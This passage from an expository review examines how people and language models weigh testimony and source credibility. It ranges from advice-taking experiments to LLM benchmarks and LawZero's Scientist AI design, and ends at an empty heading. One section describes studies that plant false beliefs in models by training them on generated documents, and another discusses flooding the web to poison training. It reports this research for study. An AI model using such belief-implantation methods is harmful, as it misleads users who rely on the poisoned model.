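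Judges gave advisors a weight of 0.32 when their description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested expertise. When the description was neutral, the weight was 0.35 for questions with one correct answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices.

Researchers usually compare these figures with 0.5. Suppose both people's errors are independent and average out to zero, and have variances σ²(judge) and σ²(advisor). If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

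(1 − w)² × σ²(judge) + w² × σ²(advisor)

This is smallest when w = σ²(judge) / (σ²(judge) + σ²(advisor)), which is 1/2 if the judge and advisor are equally accurate. Averaging their estimates then halves the variance.

A judge who always moved 39 per cent of the way toward the advice would do almost as well, with 52 per cent of her original variance. If she instead ignored the advice 22 per cent of the time and moved halfway toward it otherwise, her average weight would still be 0.39, but she would have 61 per cent of her original variance. The average weight therefore doesn't show how much accuracy people lose. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues approach this problem with a hurdle model, which can treat all-or-nothing responses separately from partial ones.

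### Whether discounting is a mistake

A weight below a half on the advice is correct if the judge is more accurate than the advisor. For example, the best weight is 0.39 if the advisor's typical error is 25 per cent larger than the judge's. Yaniv's explanation of discounting gives the judge some reason to think she is more accurate, since she knows the reasons for her own estimate but not for the advisor's. However, if two people advise each other, they can't both be right to think themselves more accurate than the other.

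The judge might also doubt whether the advisor is trying. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.78 probability that he is as accurate as she is, and that otherwise his number is worthless. Her best estimate then gives a weight of 0.78 to the midpoint between their two estimates and 0.22 to her own first estimate, which again closes 39 per cent of the gap. The detective had the same doubt about her neighbour. This doubt also gives the judge a reason to discount advice far from her own estimate, because an advisor who is guessing is more likely to give a wild number.

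*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that the usual verdict is too narrow because the same people also have to live outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can do great harm. This is a plausible explanation of the habit of underusing advice, but a weaker defence of it in experiments that describe the advisor as another participant much like the judge.

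### Tests of the testimony models

In the testimony models, belief depends on the prior, the reliability of the witnesses and how well their reports fit together. To see the effect of fit, suppose a stolen car is equally likely to be in any of ten districts, and a witness says it is in district 1, 2 or 3. If his reliability is 0.5 and the randomisation parameter is 0.3, his report raises the probability that the car is in one of those three districts from 0.3 to 0.65. A second witness with the same reliability and randomisation parameter raises that probability to 0.89 if she names the same districts, but only to 0.67 if she names districts 3, 4 and 5.

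Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, compared people's judgements of witness reports with a version of Bayes' theorem that makes the effect of coherence explicit. Their results suggest that people are sensitive to all the factors that ought to matter. This does not show that people's judgements are accurate, since they may still adjust too much or too little for each factor.

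Agreement should also affect how competent the sources seem. Suppose two people estimate a length, and they are equally likely to be both accurate or both inaccurate. Their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre if they are accurate and 5 if they are not. If their estimates differ by 1 centimetre, the probability that they are accurate rises to 0.80. If they differ by 5, it falls to about 0.01. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier use simulations and analytical arguments to show that such inferences hold under a wide range of conditions, provided the estimates are independent and unbiased. In six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, participants inferred that informants who agreed had more accurate answers.

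The models also predict how the content of a message combines with the reliability of its source. Suppose a reliable source would present a strong piece of evidence with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and a weak piece with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An unreliable source presents either with a probability of 0.5 whatever the truth is. From a prior of 0.5, belief should then rise to these values:

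| Reliability of the source | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

A better source raises the probability of the claim by 7 percentage points when the evidence is weak and by 28 when it is strong. Each increase over 0.5 is the source's reliability multiplied by what a fully reliable source would add (0.1 or 0.4). If people treated a good source as a fixed bonus, it would add the same amount in both columns. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) report two experiments in which source and content combined by multiplication, as the Bayesian account predicts. This result counts against the idea that people look at the source instead of thinking about the argument. It doesn't prove that they use Bayes' theorem, because someone who scaled every argument by her trust in the speaker would produce the same pattern.

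The models also predict that an implausible message lowers trust in its source, and the study by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch suggests that it does.

Children start to judge sources early. In experiments by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005), children watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The adults then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to believe the adult who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so. But *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reviews research in which children as young as three often sided with a majority when informants disagreed.

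### Counting one source several times

A majority is weaker evidence if its members have all copied one source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for this when they know exactly who copied what. Four computers, A to D, independently estimated the number of items in a container. Participants saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries. In one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D. In the other, each intermediary reported the average of one of those estimates and A's.

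In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original estimates by doubling each intermediary's number and subtracting 12. Averaging the numbers they saw would have given 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann measure the error on a scale from 0, for participants who fully correct for the overlap between messages, to 1, for those who average the messages as they stand. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 in the group that received overlapping messages and 0.05 in the group that did not. Most people made either nearly the whole correction or hardly any, and those with better school grades and reasoning scores neglected the overlap less.

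Averaging the messages gives computer A a weight of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. The result is still right on average, but its error has 75 per cent more variance than that of a plain average of the four estimates, making it about as accurate as an average of 2.3 independent estimates. In this round, the average of the messages, 9.88, happened to be closer to the true number, 10, than the plain average, 7.75. Over the whole experiment, though, participants with overlapping messages earned about €2.70 less than the others. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the rewards, people spent longer on the task but neglected the overlap just as much.

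The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary, which was very easy because the intermediary's message was itself the right answer. It returned when three intermediaries reported on the same two computers, although one of the messages was still the right answer. Neglect fell by about 0.25 on the scale when participants alternated between overlapping and independent messages. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people could do the arithmetic but didn't notice that they needed to.

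The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a version of the main task that people could begin when they felt ready, the median score was only 0.24.

### The illusion of consensus

Yousif and colleagues looked for the same mistake in reading the news. Participants read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it wouldn't. The four favourable articles cited either four different experts or the same expert four times. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve. Four more experiments, each with 240 people, varied the procedure or the topic.

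| What participants read | Points above comparison group, different sources | Points above comparison group, same source |
|---|---|---|
| articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| articles on Japan, with questions about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| articles on Japan, only people who had called different sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
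| articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the repeated source was nearly as persuasive as the independent ones, and none of the three differences is significant. Together, they suggest that participants discounted the repeated source by about 2 points, and probably by no more than 5 or 6. A full discount would have been at least 11 points. Participants could usually pick out the names of the sources afterwards, so they had noticed the repetition.

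Yousif and colleagues interpret the fourth row as evidence that people fail to discount a repeated source even after saying that they should. This conclusion is less well supported, because the study could easily have missed a real discount. The 6-point gap is the largest in the first four rows, and only about 40 people in each group had given the relevant answer.

In the case of the bear, by contrast, people found the favourable articles hardly more persuasive than a single article when they all relied on one student who had seen it.

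### Why people discount some shared sources and not others

One difference is what the person repeating a claim can add to it. Someone who wasn't at the school can't improve on the student's report, but journalists choose whom to quote, so an expert quoted by several of them may be better than most. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues) cites earlier studies in which participants often gave this explanation, saying that a frequently cited source seemed especially credible.

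Suppose half of all experts are good and forecast correctly 80 per cent of the time, while the rest are right half the time. A journalist is twice as likely to quote a particular good expert as a particular bad one. One article quoting one expert should then raise a reader's belief in the forecast from 0.5 to 0.70. If four journalists independently choose the same expert, she is almost certainly good, and belief should be 0.78. If they quote four independent experts who agree, it should be 0.97. The journalists' judgement therefore justifies some increase in belief when they repeat a source, but much less than four separate sources would.

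The gap narrows if the four experts aren't independent, like the economists who all read the same misleading figures before a recession. Participants in these studies may have suspected this. Connor Desai and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people did give more weight to different sources than to a repeated one, but only when the materials strongly emphasised that the sources were independent.

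People also notice repetition more easily as it continues. In experiments published in 2025, Connor Desai and colleagues showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. After one post on each side, participants saw three batches of three posts, all on the same side, and rated their confidence after each batch. The posts cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout. After the first batch, confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. It then kept rising among those who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A preregistered second experiment with posts against the crops gave the same result.

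These experiments had 132 and 146 participants after exclusions and covered a single topic, on which few people hold strong views. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded anyone in the repeated-expert group who later named more than two experts or picked a wrong name, which removed some of the people least likely to have noticed the repetition. But they excluded only 9 people this way in the first experiment and 6 in the second, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

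Averages also hide large differences between people. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, by Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims after reading posts from people who disagreed, agreed independently or agreed from shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. Independent agreement was slightly more persuasive on average, but Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23 per cent of participants consistently favoured it. An experiment with only one judgement per person could easily miss this minority.

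### When a departure from Bayes' theorem is an error

Researchers can test a Bayesian model by asking participants for their prior and their estimate of a source's reliability, then calculating what they should believe. A match shows that a person's answers are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her brake pads are unsafe, and that her mechanic says "gone" for 90 per cent of unsafe pads and 10 per cent of safe ones. If he says "gone" and she raises her probability to 0.5, she has followed Bayes' theorem. But if his real rates are 80 and 20 per cent, the same prior should have led her to only 0.31.

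Asking people for the model's inputs may also create some of the match between the model and their judgments. Someone who has just rated a witness as unreliable may feel she ought to doubt him, even if she would not otherwise have considered his reliability. Collecting the inputs from different people avoids this, as Frank and Goodman did when they measured the prior for their reference game. But if people's views vary, a model that uses average inputs can fail even when every participant is consistent. Suppose a second driver has the same prior but thinks the mechanic says "gone" half the time regardless of the pads. She stays at 0.1, so the two drivers' average belief is 0.3. Putting their average rates, 70 and 30 per cent, into Bayes' theorem gives 0.21.

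A departure from the theorem is clearly an error when participants know the relevant probabilities, understand how the reports came about and would gain from a better answer. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions. Participants had to calculate example reports correctly before they could start, and the intermediaries were computers that couldn't have chosen the best source or checked its claims. Readers of the articles about Japan had no such information, so some may have had good reason to trust the expert whom everyone quoted. Judges in the advice experiments often don't know how accurate their advisors are either. For a single judge, a weight of 0.39 could be too low, too high or right, depending on whose estimates are better.

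## Whether language models track the credibility of sources

A language model takes in other people's claims both during training and in use. During training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and picks up many claims that it later gives as answers. In use, it takes in more claims from its prompt, the text it is given to work from, which might include a user's question and a page of search results. A model might take account of who made a claim in both cases, only one, or neither, so researchers have to test the two separately.

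### Why predicting text could teach reliability, and why it need not

Suppose half the statements in a training set come from an encyclopaedia that is right 95 per cent of the time, and half from a forum that is right 55 per cent of the time. Each statement answers a yes-or-no question, and the model has to predict the true answer, which appears in other documents. Training reduces the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the encyclopaedia's answers and 0.55 to the forum's, its average loss is 0.64 bits per question. If it gives 0.75 to both, their average accuracy, the loss is 0.81 bits. Training could therefore teach the model which source is more reliable, because learning this improves its predictions.

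But the improvement comes entirely from the other documents. To predict the forum's own posts, a model needs to capture what people there say, whether or not it's true. And if a document repeats a false claim, a model that gives the words of that claim higher probability has a lower loss on that document, whoever wrote it.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) describes two more obstacles. Developers usually mix documents from many sources without labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mostly by style. The model also often processes one document at a time, so it can detect a contradiction only by comparing the document with what it has already learned, which isn't clearly labeled by source either.

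### Tags on true and false definitions

An early experiment showed that prediction alone can teach a model to rely more on one source than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, with each person's name replaced by a random string such as "xyz". Separate documents defined the strings, for example stating that xyz was Cleopatra, and each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the other tag never did.

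In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on new definitions without any questions. When they then asked about the new strings, its answers agreed more often with the definitions that carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning beforehand, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model's loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, which means it had learned to predict their text about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

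The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it grew when the tags predicted truth more reliably. Among Pythia models of different sizes, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters. It is hard to explain why the model, when asked directly whose name a string stood for, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. Real sources are much harder to learn about than these tags, because a newspaper's name doesn't open every sentence it prints, and few sources are always right or always wrong.

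### Training on false documents

Later experiments with more realistic documents found much less sensitivity to the source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They then trained another model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, from plausible recent events to the "egregious" claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. "Belief" here means that a model's answers and actions agree with the claim.

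The training often worked well. Models used the false temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and they mostly kept to their claims through a four-turn debate with another model. They believed the false claims only slightly less when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense.

To test whether credibility mattered, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents in several ways. One version attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. Belief was about the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some measures, but that change often made the documents more generic too. Belief depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. It also depended on how plausible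 the claim was. On most measures, the probability the model gave the false answers before training explained about 60 per cent of the variation in belief afterwards.

All the documents agreed, so these results don't show that a model would ignore names if good and bad sources disagreed. If the documents had been independent, even a likelihood ratio of 1.01 for each would have given a combined ratio of more than 10¹⁷⁰, and the authors' credentials would hardly have mattered. But one program wrote them all from the same description, so treating them as independent evidence would be the mistake that people made with overlapping reports in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. A stronger test would be to train a model on two conflicting sets of documents and swap the names attached to them.

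Explicit warnings don't seem to help much either. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers reduced belief only in the egregious falsehoods. In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne and colleagues report that belief in false claims rose from 2.5 to 88.6 per cent after training on documents that flagged the claims as false, compared with 92.4 per cent without the flags.

The training process may explain this. If a document has a one-line warning followed by several hundred words of false story, nearly all the words the model has to predict belong to the story, and making the story more probable reduces the loss on all of those words. The model could instead learn that the story exists and is false, which would help it predict the warning too. But the loss doesn't require the model to answer correctly when someone later asks about the claim without mentioning the document.

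### Named sources in a prompt

A prompt gives the model the source's name and the claim together. Ahdritz and Kleiman's test uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model can already know the answers. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each document had a matching web address. The models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

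There were three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy source answered the question, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model had to summarise a topic without using anything from the untrustworthy source. The table shows how often five models failed when the untrustworthy source was 4chan, an anonymous forum, and the trustworthy one was Britannica.

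| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan is the only source | 91% | 100% | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| 4chan contradicts Britannica | 18% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| summarise from both | 46% | 20% | 7% | 24% | 41% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In a similar test with news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but still answered that it didn't know which of the two colours they gave for a man's shirt was right. In its plan for one summary, it wrote that it should not rely on a piece of fan fiction, but it then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

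The top row is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. If a forum post is the only source for an agency's budget, its figure is still the best available guess. A model that repeats the figure may therefore be ignoring the instruction to abstain rather than overrating the forum. When the sources contradicted each other, a model only had to prefer the better one, and models that reason before answering usually did. The summaries are more worrying because the same models included claims from a source they could reject in a direct comparison.

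### Misjudging a source, or not using the judgement

A language model may give a bad source too much weight because it misjudges the source's reliability, or because it judges it correctly but doesn't use that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these failures in 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They asked numerical questions, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told the model that a news site had given a certain answer, and asked again. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites had reliability scores based on several published sets of ratings.

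For the same question and the same multiplier, models moved further in response to the more reliable site in 51 or 52 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at keeping correct answers and at moving towards the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sites. The results were similar when Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the user's account of what the site said, which gave them less reason to doubt it.

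Ashkinaze and colleagues also had models rate each site before revising their answers. These ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the models judged the sites moderately well. The size of the revisions correlated with the models' own ratings at 0.46 and with the published scores at 0.089. They conclude that models both misjudge sources and fail to apply the judgements they make.

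The correlation of 0.46 between ratings and revisions may overstate how much the models used their ratings. They gave each rating while revising an answer, so an implausible claim could have lowered both. If a site's standing affected revisions only through the rating, a simple linear model would predict a correlation of about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, between the published scores and the revisions, roughly twice the observed value. However, 1 is not a realistic maximum for these correlations, because the revisions are measured in each question's own units. A revision to a country's population will usually be larger than a revision to a teacher–pupil ratio, whoever the source is.

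Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, made the two failures easier to tell apart by putting the sources' track records in the prompt. In each scenario, two sources disagreed about which of two answers was correct. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped the records and left everything else the same. The table gives results for six of the 13 models they tested.

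| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how much a model's choices should change in the simplest case, although Zhang and colleagues don't treat any size of change as correct. If every level of accuracy is equally likely beforehand, seven correct reports out of eight suggest an accuracy of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and four out of eight suggest 0.5. A source that is right half the time provides no evidence, so if both answers started out equally likely, the better source's answer has a probability of 0.8. A model that always picks the likelier answer should change its choices by 100 points after the swap,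 and one that picks each answer as often as it is likely to be true should change them by 60. The first three models in the table changed their choices by less than 60 points, although they could nearly always identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol changed its choices by the full 100 points, but a choice between two answers doesn't reveal whether its degree of belief was 0.8 or 0.99.

Models also differed in which kinds of evidence they used. GPT-5.4 made little use of track records, but its choices changed by 75 points when two speakers reported separate observations instead of both passing on the same one. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by only 2 points when a report was repeated and 6 when a second speaker passed it on, but by 59 when the second report came from a separate observation. This model largely avoided the double counting that people are prone to. But the order of the reports in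 the text, which had no bearing on the truth, also changed its choices by 44 points.

Some models that ignored a track record used it when given more help. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26. Organising the same facts by source made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh the evidence raised the effect to 64 points. With the same help, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B still barely used track records.

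### How far a good record extends

A source's good record on one subject may be weak evidence of its reliability on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two forecasters in an imaginary village. One had predicted the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20, the other in 10. Each forecaster then endorsed explanations of events in the village. Some of the proposed causes were natural, such as conditions in the goat pens that led to a fever, and others were spiritual, such as the spirits of the burial ground.

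Five models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it. The difference was at most 6 points for spiritual explanations. The forecasters' track records hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B's credence in either kind of explanation.

The models gave spiritual explanations low starting credence, but this doesn't fully account for the gap. By the same method as before, 18 correct forecasts out of 20 give an estimated accuracy of 19/22, or 0.86, and a likelihood ratio of 6.3. If the record carried over completely, an explanation with a prior probability of 0.05 would rise to 0.25 when the better forecaster endorsed it and stay at 0.05 when the other did, a difference of 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at about 0.05 and showed no difference between the two. Guan also asked the models to answer as residents of a village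 where spirits exist. This raised the starting values to between 26 and 63, but the gap remained in four of the five models.

This seems reasonable, since someone can be good at predicting rivers without knowing anything about spirits. It also means that a single reliability score for each source would misrepresent how these models weigh testimony, and probably how they should. It's less clear that the forecaster's explanation of his success should have affected their judgments. When he said that a river spirit had told him the levels, rather than that he had read them off a marked post, his advantage on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points, although his record was the same. In two models, it shrank about as much when he said he had an intuitive sense of the river, so they may have been responding to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

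In another of Guan's experiments, models judged obscure spiritual statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the scientist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve comparisons, but after Guan rewrote the statements using physics vocabulary, they rated the scientist higher in ten of twelve. They seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the subject. The statements were meaningless, so neither people nor models could be right about them. There were also only two statements of each kind.

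### Whether a speaker believes what she says

To weigh testimony, a listener must also distinguish what is true from what the speaker believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is strange to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but someone who asserts that it's raining presents herself as believing it. The sentence isn't strange if she is only reading it aloud.

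In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like this. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd, and rated them between ordinary sentences and contradictions, as people do. When a pupil read the first half from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, the share of answers that accepted the sentence rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first and by 40 if they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the share rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

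Zheng and colleagues then used the RSA framework to test whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model which sentences a speaker could say in various states of evidence and belief and, separately, which states a speaker could be in if she said a given sentence. A pragmatic listener would work out the second set of answers from the first, but the models' answers didn't match. For example, they answered that a speaker who had evidence of rain but didn't believe it would say only that it wasn't raining, but also that she might say Moore's sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about a famous kind of sentence and were not working out what a speaker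 must believe to assert it.

### What "represents credibility" can mean

Saying that a language model represents a source's credibility could mean that researchers can decode credibility from the model's internal state, that credibility affects the model's answers, or that it affects them by the right amount. There is good evidence for the first two in particular models, but little for the third.

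Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models pictures of news articles that differed only in the newspaper's name, and asked whether each showed a credible, trustworthy news source. In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" ranged from over 0.99 for the *New York Times* to 0.01 for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though with so few outlets the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the professional ranking.

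Liao and Cao looked for this judgement inside the model using a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some property from a network's internal numbers. A probe sorted the outlets into high and low credibility perfectly at every layer, even the earliest. This is very weak evidence of such a judgement, because a probe could do it just by recognising the outlets' names, and similar probes had some success even at learning arbitrary labels for them. A stricter test used a probe to predict the credibility scores of outlets it had not been fitted to. This probe did best at layer 19, where it explained 79 per cent of the variation.

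Decoding a score doesn't show that the model uses it, but changing the model's internal state gave Liao and Cao good evidence that it does. They copied the internal state from an image with the *Daily Mail*'s name into the model's processing of an image with the *National Enquirer*'s. Copying from the early layers made almost no difference, but copying from layer 19 onwards changed the credibility score. A trusted name could also outweigh signs of poor sourcing in the article, and adjusting the internal state reduced this effect by 41 per cent.

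Liao and Cao call the effect of the name a failure of reliability, but the question they asked doesn't establish this, because the *New York Times* can be a credible source even if one of its articles cites nobody. Testing whether the model gives the name too much weight would require asking how probable the article's claims are and comparing the answer with some standard.

Two studies use games of chance, where the correct answer can be calculated. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models evidence about a coin, followed by new tosses, and measured how many new tosses the earlier evidence was worth. Sixty-four earlier tosses should count as 64, but they counted as between 20 and 53 when the model saw the full sequence, and as between 9 and 151 when it saw only the totals. If 48 of the 64 earlier tosses were heads and only 4 of 16 new ones are, the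 probability of heads on the next toss should be 0.65. A model that counts the earlier tosses as 9 would estimate 0.44, and one that counts them as 151 would estimate 0.70.

Li and colleagues also gave the model a report of the probability of heads from a source with a stated record of accuracy. The weight the model gave this report depended on the wording of the question. With one wording, no number of new tosses changed the model's answer. With another wording that should have produced the same answer, the report had as much weight as 54 tosses. A model can therefore give the same answer as an ideal listener but change it far too little or too much in response to new evidence.

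Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested reports from people. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and a participant draws a chip from one of them and says what colour it is. The model has to state how often it thinks the participant tells the truth. Suppose 70 per cent of the chips in the first urn are red and 30 per cent in the second, and the participant tells the truth 80 per cent of the time. The probability that he says "red" is then

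0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the mostly red urn

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for the mostly blue urn

His report has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.3 for a chip shown directly to the model. If the model treats him as truthful 50 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the model in effect ignores the report.

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with ten versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, changing only the description of the participant. The version with the largest gap discarded the report 46 per cent of the time when the participant was Black and 9 per cent when he was white, often with an explanation that race had not been taken into account. When it did assess the participants, it assigned slightly more trust to the Black ones, so those cases alone would not have revealed the problem. To disregard race properly, the model should have given each report the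 same weight as one from a participant whose race was not given.

When warned that reports were sometimes inaccurate, the models discarded them about twice as often. Scoring the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds, and telling them after each round whether the participant had been right, worked better. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five versions tested.

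## Building a system that keeps claims apart from facts

Developers usually train language models on text that doesn't separate what happened from what somebody said happened. LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that learns the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". Its design, Scientist AI, centres on the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a system that learns to explain what people say, instead of continuing their sentences, is less likely to pick up people's goals. Although their main concern is safety, the design is also a plan for weighing testimony on a very large scale.

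### Turning text into records

The first step, contextualisation, rewrites every source as two kinds of records. A factual observation is a measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Anything that isn't clearly a factual observation becomes a communication act.

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which claims that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" at 9.8 m/s². The recorded statement is that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the same point about Ptolemy. It is a fact that he wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't.

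| Source | Record | Claim to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| the Flat Earth Society's FAQ | the FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward | the Earth is accelerating upward |
| Bengio says "Hello!" | Bengio said "Hello!" | none |
| someone says "Red is the best colour" | this person said that red is the best colour | none, because it expresses a preference |
| a program prints 42 | the program's output is 42 | none, because the output is known |

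The claims in the last column are worded as plain facts, just as observations are, but this doesn't mean that the system accepts them. A plainly worded statement counts as evidence only if it is in the dataset. Otherwise it is a hypothesis.

The two kinds of record are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Neither is a single measurement or a proof. Yet the paper also treats published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system needn't accept the current consensus. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions are settled enough to count as observations. Even a measurement usually enters a dataset as someone's record of what an instrument showed.

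Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the project as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. A related project, *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026), annotates a language model's training text with factual anchors, such as times and places, and with the writer's "cognitive intent". These annotations add context but do not sort the text into observations and communication acts.

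### The claim as a latent variable

Whenever someone asserts a claim, the second step adds the truth of that claim as a latent variable. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that might account for a record, and the paper requires it to include this one. For the FAQ, it must propose that the Earth is accelerating upward, and it might also propose that the FAQ's writers want to defend a flat Earth. The Predictor then estimates how probable each proposal is.

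The ideal answer is the posterior probability of a statement y, given all the records D and any further condition x in the question:

P(y | x, D)

The calculation starts from a prior over causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others. Shorter programs get a higher prior. The claim in the FAQ should end up with a probability near zero because it conflicts with many other records. For example, instruments measure slightly weaker gravity at the equator than at the poles, but a disc that accelerated upward as a whole would make things equally heavy everywhere.

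Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a model trained on the raw text would come to repeat it, while a contextualised system would only learn more about the people who say it. The second claim holds only if the system also has a good model of those people. If it treated a million such pages as conditionally independent, they would combine into overwhelming evidence that the Earth is flat, even if each had a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. To discount the flood, the system has to infer that the pages have a common cause, such as a campaign, that would have produced them whatever the shape of the Earth. Contextualisation keeps the information needed for this inference but does not itself make the inference.

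### A drug, its maker and a regulator

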